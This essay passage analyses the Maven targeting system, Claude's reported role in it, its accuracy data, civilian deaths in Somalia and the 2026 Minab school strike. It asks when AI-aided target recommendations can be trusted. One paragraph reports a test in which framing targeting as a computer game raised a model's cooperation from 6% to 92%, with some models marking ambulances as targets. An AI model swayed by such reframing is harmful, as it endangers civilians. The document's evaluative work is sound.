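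### What Maven's users see

Google was an early partner in Maven but dropped out after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest, and the data company Palantir took over. In Democracy Now!'s March 2026 interview *The AI War on Iran*, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who has written a book about the programme, says that Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and other companies make algorithms that detect objects in images. Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, the platform that shows users the results. Manson compares the platform to "Google Earth for war", a map with white dots that give information such as coordinates, elevation, what is there and whether it is friendly.

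In an October 2026 message, the Marine Corps described the Maven Smart System as government-owned, contractor-operated commercial software that integrates data for all joint functions. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that the system combines object detections from drone video with satellite imagery, troop records and supply information.

A dot on the map can look more specific than the detection it represents. The programme had aimed to tell men, women and children apart, but Manson reports that Microsoft at one early stage found finer categories too hard and settled for two, people and vehicles. Under those categories, an algorithm that labels a child "person" is correct, but the label doesn't help an operator who has to distinguish civilians from fighters.

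The algorithms later improved. Manson says that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States used them to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukraine, which in one case hit a suspected mobile missile launcher 18 minutes later. A missile launcher is military by its nature, so recognising one nearly settles its status, but recognising a two-storey building does not, because a building is military only if someone is using it that way.

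### Claude's role and its replacements

Most of what is known about Claude's part in Maven comes from the press. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets in the 2026 war with Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian added that Palantir's system recommended weapons and evaluated the legal grounds for strikes. Military Times reports that Claude itself ranked targets and drafted legal justifications. The BBC's sources, as summarised in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, described a more modest role. They said analysts looked through satellite images and drone video in Maven, and Claude and other language models then helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page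 reports for superiors.

Officials have said more about Claude's removal. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A spokesperson later confirmed to MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

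According to the BBC's sources, however, as cited in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, the military was still using Claude a week before the department's statement, including in operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if the remaining use was outside Maven, though the same sources described Claude as embedded in it. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says the replacements are models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and openly available ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.

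A Pentagon memo in March made the platform a programme of record, which secures its long-term funding. Since 1 October, Marine Corps units at every level have been able to get accounts for their personnel.

The change of models matters a great deal to a reliabilist. London's aspirin is the same chemical in every patient and every decade, but a track record that Maven built with Claude does not automatically carry over to Maven with ChatGPT or Grok, even if the map looks the same. Michael said that users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Neither remark is about how often the models are right. Sankar's claims are also about speed. He told CBS that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. In March he had compared Iran with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, saying that one person had planned twice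 as many targets in two weeks.

### What the 60% figure measures

The most widely quoted figure for Maven's accuracy is that it correctly identifies objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times repeated the 60% figure in March 2026 and credited Pentagon data that Bloomberg had published in 2024, so the figure is at least two years old and predates the replacement of Claude. It measures how often Maven recognizes objects in images, not how many of its proposed targets were lawful.

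A figure like "60% accurate" is ambiguous even as a measure of object recognition. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them tanks, and finds 60 of the tanks. If it also mislabels 10 of the other 900 vehicles as tanks, 60 of its 70 "tank" labels are right, or 86%. If it mislabels 90, only 60 of 150 are right, or 40%. Either detector could be called "60% accurate" because it finds 60% of the tanks, but an operator looking at a "tank" label needs to know what percentage of those labels are right.

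London's own standard favours the analysts, since they did better in the same comparison. The usual reply is that Maven can search far more imagery than people have time to look at, and a tool that finds 60% of the tanks in images nobody would have opened is still useful. That is a good reason to use Maven to decide where people should look, but not to accept its labels unchecked.

An AI system's confidence rating can be a poor guide to its accuracy. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One that an experimental Air Force system had been right about 25% of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90%. Simpson blamed the training data. Defense One explained that the system had learned from images of a single missile seen at a slant, then received images of several missiles from another sensor looking almost straight down.

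### The vehicle at Barisha

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a strike in which Maven's detection seems to have been correct. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home after a day's work at an olive press. According to Manson's book, on which Shabibi relies, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

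Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that helicopters arrived and the vehicle was suddenly hit. He lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. His two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After an NPR investigation, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

If this account is right, a test of object recognition would count Barisha as a success, because there was a vehicle. But the strike's justification depended on who was in it, and that would have remained unknown even with a detector that was 100% accurate and an attribution graph that correctly traced the path from wheels and headlights to "vehicle". Somebody had to infer "threat" from "vehicle near the raid", and neither Maven's record nor its mechanism supported that inference.

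### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also examined whether Maven had changed the amount of civilian harm. According to Manson, the military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so conditions there should have been fairly similar to the training data. The Intercept and Airwars jointly published Shabibi's analysis in November 2026 as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. It concluded that there was no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

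The method was a comparison of the two years before the introduction with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, gives these figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

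Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from strikes being deadlier on average. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from roughly 9 of 64 to about 31 of 153, is also statistically weak. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. These figures do not rule out that Maven contributed to the rise in deaths, because one of its purposes was to find more targets, and it may have contributed to the larger number of strikes.

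The rules had also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed an Obama-era requirement of near certainty before a strike. Lower-level commanders could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. It is uncertain how much the new rules changed in practice. Informed Comment (2018) reported that General Thomas Waldhauser, who commanded US forces in Africa, said that April that he would keep the near-certainty standard for avoiding civilian deaths. The designation also came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period already included many months under the looser rules.

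The counts are disputed. Airwars compiles them from news reports, military statements, human rights groups, freedom of information requests and Somali social media. *Appendix A* (2023), a dataset from UCLA's law school, took 329 likely US airstrikes from the Airwars records and found that US Africa Command had claimed 245 of them. The CIA may have carried out some of the rest, but it neither confirms nor denies its attacks, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. The command admits to six civilian deaths in all its years of operations in Somalia, while Airwars estimates up to 170, according to a Guardian report cited in Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*.

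A better comparison would be between strikes that used Maven and strikes in the same months that did not. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the Intercept article says this makes significant conclusions nearly impossible. The article contains no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson responded that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians, but Bot Mutiny's summary mentions no figures to support this. The analysis is weak evidence that Maven caused deaths, but a stronger objection to the claim that Maven has a proven record of preventing them, since nobody has published such a record.

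### Which success rate applies to one building

Even if the Pentagon published a good record, an operator would still have to decide which part of it applied to the case at hand. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. Any single case belongs to many classes with different success rates, and the rates alone don't determine which one to use. Critics of reliabilism raise the same difficulty when they ask which process has to be reliable, for instance Maven as a whole or Maven in snow.

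In the invented building example, imagine that someone has checked 1,000 of the system's past recommendations:

| Past recommendations | Number | Right |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | 1,000 | 92% |
| Sites in towns | 100 | 50% |
| Sites in towns, with a database entry over three years old | 8 | 25% |

The building belongs to all three classes. An operator who hears "92%" will be much too confident if most of those successes were isolated desert outposts. The class in the last row most closely resembles the building, but with only two successes in eight, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, which here probably means the second row. His advice does not help when two equally narrow classes have different success rates, such as "sites in towns" and "sites photographed in clear weather".

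Physicians have this problem too. A drug that helps 80% of trial patients may not help an 85-year-old with kidney disease if the trial excluded people like her. But physicians usually find out whether a patient recovered, and they don't face an enemy who adapts to their methods. A targeting system's success rate can fall just because the enemy has learned what it detects. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged.

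The wording of a request can change how a language model responds. In November 2026 the testing company Vals AI asked 14 models to pick military targets in simulated drone footage. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports that GPT-6 Astra's cooperation rate rose from 6% to 92% when the testers said the task was a computer game. Some models repeatedly marked ambulances and civilian vehicles as targets. Vals did not test Maven and says that its study does not measure accuracy in real combat. But the makers of several of these models also supply Maven, so a test of Maven should use the instructions that its operators give.

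### Recognising an unfamiliar case

A readout might help by showing that a case is unlike those in the test. Engineers could record the network's internal activity on every tested case and compare each new case with it. For a single feature, the comparison is simple:

distance = (activity in the new case − average activity in tested cases) ÷ standard deviation in tested cases

If an "antenna" feature averaged 10 in testing with a standard deviation of 2, and it now reads 18, the new case is four standard deviations from the average and the tested success rate may not apply. In 2018 Lee and colleagues used a version of this measure that accounts for how the numbers in a layer vary together, and it detected unfamiliar images well on standard test sets. An attribution graph full of error terms, like the one for scrambled capitals, would be a similar sign to an operator that the input was unusual.

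Such a warning does not require anyone to understand the features, so critics of interpretability can count it among their less demanding safeguards. But it will miss some important cases. A network may process an unfamiliar object in a familiar way because it never learned to tell the difference. The distance will also be small when the input is familiar but its meaning has changed, as with the ambulance office. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, may have involved a similar change of use.

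Understanding the mechanism can give testers a reason to choose one reference class over another, which a distance measure cannot. There are far too many possible classes to test them all. If a readout shows that the system's successes depended on the database entry, testers know to separate fresh entries from old ones. If it shows that the network recognises antennas by their shadows, they should test it at noon and under cloud. The asthma rule was useful in this way, because researchers learned from it which patients to worry about. Testers would still have to measure the success rate in each class, and the readout could be wrong about what mattered. But a reliabilist has no reason to reject evidence about the mechanism, and could add it to the four kinds of evidence that Durán and Formanek list.

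### The test record an operator would need

An operator who relies on performance should be able to see a test record for the current software version, including the language model inside it. The test should have measured how often the claim shown on the screen was correct. For the invented building, that claim is "active command post", and a score for finding antennas is no substitute. The record should state how and how recently the testers established the truth about each site. It should also give the share of "command post" recommendations that were wrong, broken down by terrain, weather, sensor and age of data, and list what those sites turned out to be. Mistaking an ambulance office for a command post is much more worrying than mistaking a command post for barracks.

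The number of cases matters as much as the percentage. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent test cases, the highest error rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is:

highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Eight results without an error are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate as high as 31%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 such results, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300, all from sites in towns like this one.

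The tests should also have included real operators working at the speed of a real campaign, and some wrong recommendations, since the clinicians in Jabbour's study did worse with a biased model than with none. Somebody has to keep checking the system after it enters service, and withdraw the test record when the supplier replaces the model. If the operator can find no record of how the system performs in towns, the recommendation can still be a reason to send a drone to take a new picture of the yard.

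## The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the US military's target record still listed it as part of that base. The case closely resembles the invented command post because the record did not reflect the building's change of use.

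### The strike and the number of dead

The Associated Press reconstructed the morning from interviews, video and satellite images in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Hundreds of children were probably in the building when the staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran. The staff called parents to pick up their children early. One father collected his ten-year-old son, went on to a supermarket, and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

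It is unclear how many missiles hit the school. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports two Tomahawk cruise missiles. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, reports three and states that the second hit a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. The Associated Press could not verify any number.

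There is much less doubt about who fired the missiles. Munitions experts judged the fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use that missile. In March, officials told several news organisations that a preliminary military inquiry had found US forces probably responsible. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which carried out the attack, came closest to an admission in May. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), a newsletter article, quotes him as conceding that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

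The monitoring group Airwars has the most detailed count of the dead. According to the Associated Press, it identified 157 people and puts the total between 157 and 168. Those identified include 123 children aged 13 or younger and 34 adults, of whom 26 worked at the school and five were parents. Shalev gives the Minab prosecutor's figure of 156, including 120 schoolchildren. The Associated Press reports that Iranian state media gave a toll of 168, but Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report, that they reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, 182 in total. Iranian authorities told *The New York Times* that at least 175 people had died, according to *Iran*, a March 2026 statement by Human Rights Watch. Ali and Stewart (2026) reported in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* that Iran's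 ambassador to the UN in Geneva spoke of 150 dead students.

Iran's government used the deaths heavily in its propaganda, which is a reason to be cautious about the higher official figures. But the prosecutor's total differs by only one from the number of people Airwars identified, so the scale of the killing is not seriously in doubt.

### A school on former base land

Just Security, relying on *New York Times* reporting and satellite imagery, says the school was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. In that time, a fence was put up, the watchtowers were taken down and three public entrances were opened. The school also gained a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. In commercial images analysed by Bloomberg, the dividing walls and entrances appear complete by 2017, and a soccer pitch and play markings are visible in 2018.

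The neighbouring buildings still belonged to the Guard's navy and were a lawful target. Some pupils were children of officers who worked there, and others came from local families. Children are civilians whatever their parents do, so the presence of officers' children did not affect the school's status. UN investigators found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

The school was also easy to find without satellite imagery. Archived copies of its website describe it as adjacent to the Guard compound, and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) mentions that Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings.

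### The target record and the 2019 note

Nearly everything known about how the school became a target comes from anonymous sources, whose accounts point to outdated information. Two sources told Ali and Stewart that the officials who prepared the target had apparently used out-of-date intelligence. An official told The Intercept, for its *Pentagon Report*, that CENTCOM had used long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency. *The New York Times* identified that agency as the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

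The DIA oversees the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official database from which the US military develops targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes it as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its planned replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), should automate much of that work but is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

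In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the Minab site and recorded them in a tool with no link to the official database, so the information never reached the people who chose targets. Accounts differ on what the analyst had understood. The Los Angeles Times describes remarks about modifications to the site, while an official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. The difference matters because a note about a modification such as a new wall would have warranted a closer look, while a note identifying the building as a school should have been enough to remove it from the target list, at least until someone had checked.

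The reports about imagery are harder to reconcile. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a *New York Times* report that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. An image of that age would date from about 2019, when the fence, the entrances and the play markings were already there. Perhaps the image was older than reported, or too coarse to show them. Or it may have shown these features and nobody recognised them as signs of a school, in which case a newer image would have helped only if someone had studied it closely.

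The Decoder also reports that people reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database. If each review had given the entry a new "last checked" date, the entry would have looked current even though its information was more than a decade old.

The most damaging claim, reported by Cohen, is that senior commanders bypassed alerts in critical databases warning that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The claim rests on unnamed sources, and the alerts may have been general warnings that did not mention a school.

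### Whether an AI system proposed the school

Albergotti, writing for the news site Semafor in March, reported that people, not AI, were to blame. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told him that the Guard compound was a deliberate target, meaning one selected in advance, and that it probably came from a list CENTCOM had maintained for decades. The AI tools of the time helped mostly with unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than human analysts, and even an internet search could have revealed the school.

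Six months later, people involved in the Pentagon's investigation gave the Los Angeles Times an account with a different emphasis. They said the site was entered into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and the system listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. They said work on target lists that used to take staff hours had taken several minutes. By their account, some CENTCOM personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

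The two accounts are mostly compatible, since Albergotti's sources described where the error came from and the investigators described why nobody caught it. But Albergotti's statement that the early suspicion of AI was wrong now looks too strong, because over-reliance on a tool can contribute to a disaster even when the tool works as designed.

It remains unknown what "recommended" meant in practice. A language model may have proposed the site, a simpler program may have ranked it, or an officer may have used the software to assemble a list. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but no public source says that the school was one of them. Just Security notes that officials had said an error by an AI geospatial tool was unlikely. The New Indian Express article *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school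 strike* says that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

The military had other chances to catch the error. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian harm teams by roughly 90%, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site, according to the Los Angeles Times, though it is uncertain whether they would have spotted the school. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the cuts had also stopped work on updating the military's no-strike lists. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, but nobody has said publicly whether CENTCOM used it.

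### The unpublished investigation

Cohen reported that within a week of the strike, analysts had finished the first two stages of a standard damage assessment, which pointed to the United States. By early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage, a full review of the imagery and other intelligence. A US official told him that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, was meant to replace it. The general submitted findings in April, and CENTCOM kept them. The official said the delay was due to the need to investigate failures that went back years.

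On 16 September, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Five days later, the Los Angeles Times reported that the Pentagon's investigation had been nearly complete for several months.

The Pentagon had still not published the report in mid-October. Sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was ongoing. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days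 would not start while the Pentagon says it is still investigating.

### A thought experiment with a perfect graph

In the following invented case, planners order a language model to find sites whose loss would paralyse the Guard's navy on the first day. They also give it database records, one of which reads "Minab, IRGC Navy compound, support building, active". The model recommends the building as a first-day target. The planners have a perfect attribution graph, without the gaps and mistaken labels of real ones.

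In the graph, the words "IRGC Navy" and "compound" activate a feature for Guard naval facilities. The order activates a feature for wanted naval targets. Both lead to a feature for sites that fit the order, and from there to the recommendation. As an argument, the route looks like this:

1. The record lists the building as part of a Guard naval base.
2. Buildings on a naval base are normally military objectives.
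3. The order asks for the Guard's naval sites.
4. The building fits the order.

The first three statements are true, and the fourth follows if the record still describes the building. The network has computed correctly from a false premise, as in the earlier example of the flats. Technicians could test the route by changing "support building" to "primary school" in the record. A well-behaved model would then withdraw the recommendation, which would show that it handles schools properly when the record identifies them. If the fence had never gone up and the building still held naval stores, the original record would produce the same graph and the test would have the same result.

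A human reviewer could make the same mistake. Just Security points out that US military lawyers review targets throughout the process, but a legal review based on the old classification would not have revealed the error. The lawyer would apply the right rule to the building as the record described it and conclude that it was a lawful target. The military made a similar mistake without AI in 1999, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had relied on an outdated map.

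### What could have exposed the error

The date of the record's last real observation would have told planners how much to worry. Suppose that 2% of buildings on military compounds pass to civilian use each year. The share of records that are now wrong depends on their age:

share now wrong = 1 − (1 − yearly rate of change)^years

If 2% of records become wrong each year, about 18% would be wrong after ten years. At a quarter of that yearly rate, about 5% would be wrong after ten years, or 49 in a list of 1,000. A record's date is a reason to check it but can't show whether it is wrong.

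A current image would have been far more informative, because a walled-off yard with a play area and its own street entrances is much more likely at a school than at a naval store. Bases sometimes have playgrounds for resident families, so the image would not have been conclusive, but it would have raised enough doubt to trigger the legal presumption that a place normally used as a school is civilian.

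A public listing is weaker evidence than an image, because an enemy could invent a school to protect a depot. But a listing takes very little effort to find. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. In Minab the website, the listing and the imagery all indicated a school, and faking this would have required an elaborate deception, including years of painted walls and visible play areas.

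The analyst's note was the most direct evidence and the hardest for planners to find themselves. An attribution graph would not have helped, because it covers only what the model received and how the model used it, and the note was in another system. The graph would look the same whether or not the note existed. To notice the gap, someone has to know what evidence a complete file should contain, such as an image from the past month, and see that it is missing.

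Wes Bryant, a former targeting adviser at the Pentagon, described the usual remedy to The Intercept. He said that an image and an initial intelligence report are "just the start", and that a targeter should corroborate them with other intelligence and examine the site and the civilians around it in as near to real time as possible. These steps rely on provenance and fresh observation, and don't require knowing how a model works.

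### How a graph could still have helped

A graph might still have directed people to check the right building. Suppose the planners have 1,000 recommendations and only a few days, so they cannot recheck everything. The graphs show that 150 of the recommendations, including the one for the school, depended almost entirely on a single record more than five years old. At ten minutes each, checking those 150 against current imagery would take 25 hours of work, or five hours for five analysts.

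An ordinary log of the model's inputs could not always do this. Suppose the model had received a recent image of the school as well as the old record. The log would list both, and a hurried officer might assume they agreed. If the graph showed that the recommendation came from the old label and almost not at all from the image, the officer would know that neither the model nor any person had yet used the image to check the label. A graph could also show that the model had the record's date but had not used it, and engineers could then look for the same computational fault in every other recommendation.

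This is a good argument for interpretability. Its main weakness is that a simple rule, such as flagging any record older than five years, would have caught the same building without a graph. If Cohen's sources are right, the databases already contained warnings about old intelligence and commanders went ahead anyway. They might also have gone ahead if a graph had given them one more warning.

A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and that these have already caught some anomalies. No independent test of the functions is public. They also bring back the danger of misplaced reliance, because officers who know that Maven now checks for stale records may be even less inclined to check for themselves.

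### Whether verification was feasible

The legal analyses concentrate on the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Just Security argues that this duty requires at least reasonably current data. The school was a fixed building, and its conversion was visible in unclassified satellite images. Under US doctrine, targeting officers should review intelligence from all sources and not simply accept a label from a database. On this view, the failure to verify is a violation of the law separate from the attack on a civilian object.

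Human Rights Watch reached much the same conclusion in March. Its Washington director, Sarah Yager, said the reported findings could not "be boiled down to a blameless mistake" and that the military had clearly not taken all feasible precautions. Her inference is strong, even though the public did not then know what checks CENTCOM had made. A bad result alone does not prove that the checks were poor, but missing something visible in a commercial image means that they were either absent or badly done.

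The United States has not published a detailed legal defence. A senior official told the Los Angeles Times that the country does not target civilians, and Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. The best available defence is probably that the strike was an honest and reasonable mistake. Just Security notes that the United States treats an attack as lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. CENTCOM could argue that it trusted the agency responsible for the classification and had more than 1,000 targets to prepare.

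The shortage of time does not help this defence much. The strike cell in Kabul believed a bomber was minutes away, whereas in Minab the United States chose the date of the attack and the length of the target list, and the building had stood there for years. A government that sets itself an impossible schedule can't easily argue that the schedule made checking impracticable. The defence would be stronger if there had been an urgent reason to strike that building that morning.

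A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it adequately, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This differs from the account in which an old database label passed through the system, although they could both be true if the label made the intelligence seem credible. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had committed a war crime. It concluded that they had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly. The Department of Defense declined to comment on the report, according to the Los Angeles Times.

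Just Security considers a war crimes conviction unlikely because the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. Human Rights Watch also counts reckless violations as war crimes, so part of the disagreement is about the legal test. The rest is about what commanders knew. If they dismissed warnings that their data were old, the case for recklessness is stronger than it looked in March, though a general warning about old data is much less incriminating than a note that the building was a school.

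### What investigators could learn from the mechanism

Just Security asks whether an AI tool "laundered" the old classification, giving a stale label a false appearance of analysis. If Maven only copied the label from one screen to another, an ordinary log would show it. If a language model received the old record's date and gave it no weight, or turned "support building" into a confident description of an active naval headquarters, a mechanistic record of its internal activity might show how that happened. Human Rights Watch wants Congress to examine AI's role in choosing targets, and the mechanistic record would be useful there too.

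Most of the other legal questions need different evidence. Satellite images show whether the building was a school. Access logs and interviews can establish whether anyone opened a current image before approving the strike. To establish whether commanders saw a warning and dismissed it, investigators would need to know what the software displayed and what the commanders did next. Just Security also asks whether anyone reassessed the target between the first missile and the later ones, which investigators would have to determine from launch times and communications.

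Just Security suggests Article 92 of the US military's criminal code as a basis for punishing individuals. The article covers dereliction of duty and does not require intent to hit a school. Prosecutors would need to identify a service member who had a duty to update or verify the record, knew or should have known of that duty, and neglected it. The main evidence would be orders and job descriptions, which are not found in a model's internals.

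Even the questions about AI may now be hard to answer. Investigators can compute an attribution graph months after an event, but only with the exact model and input. The military has since removed Claude from Maven. If Claude did process the Minab record, investigators could graph its recommendation only if someone had saved the prompt and the retrieved documents and kept that version of the model available.
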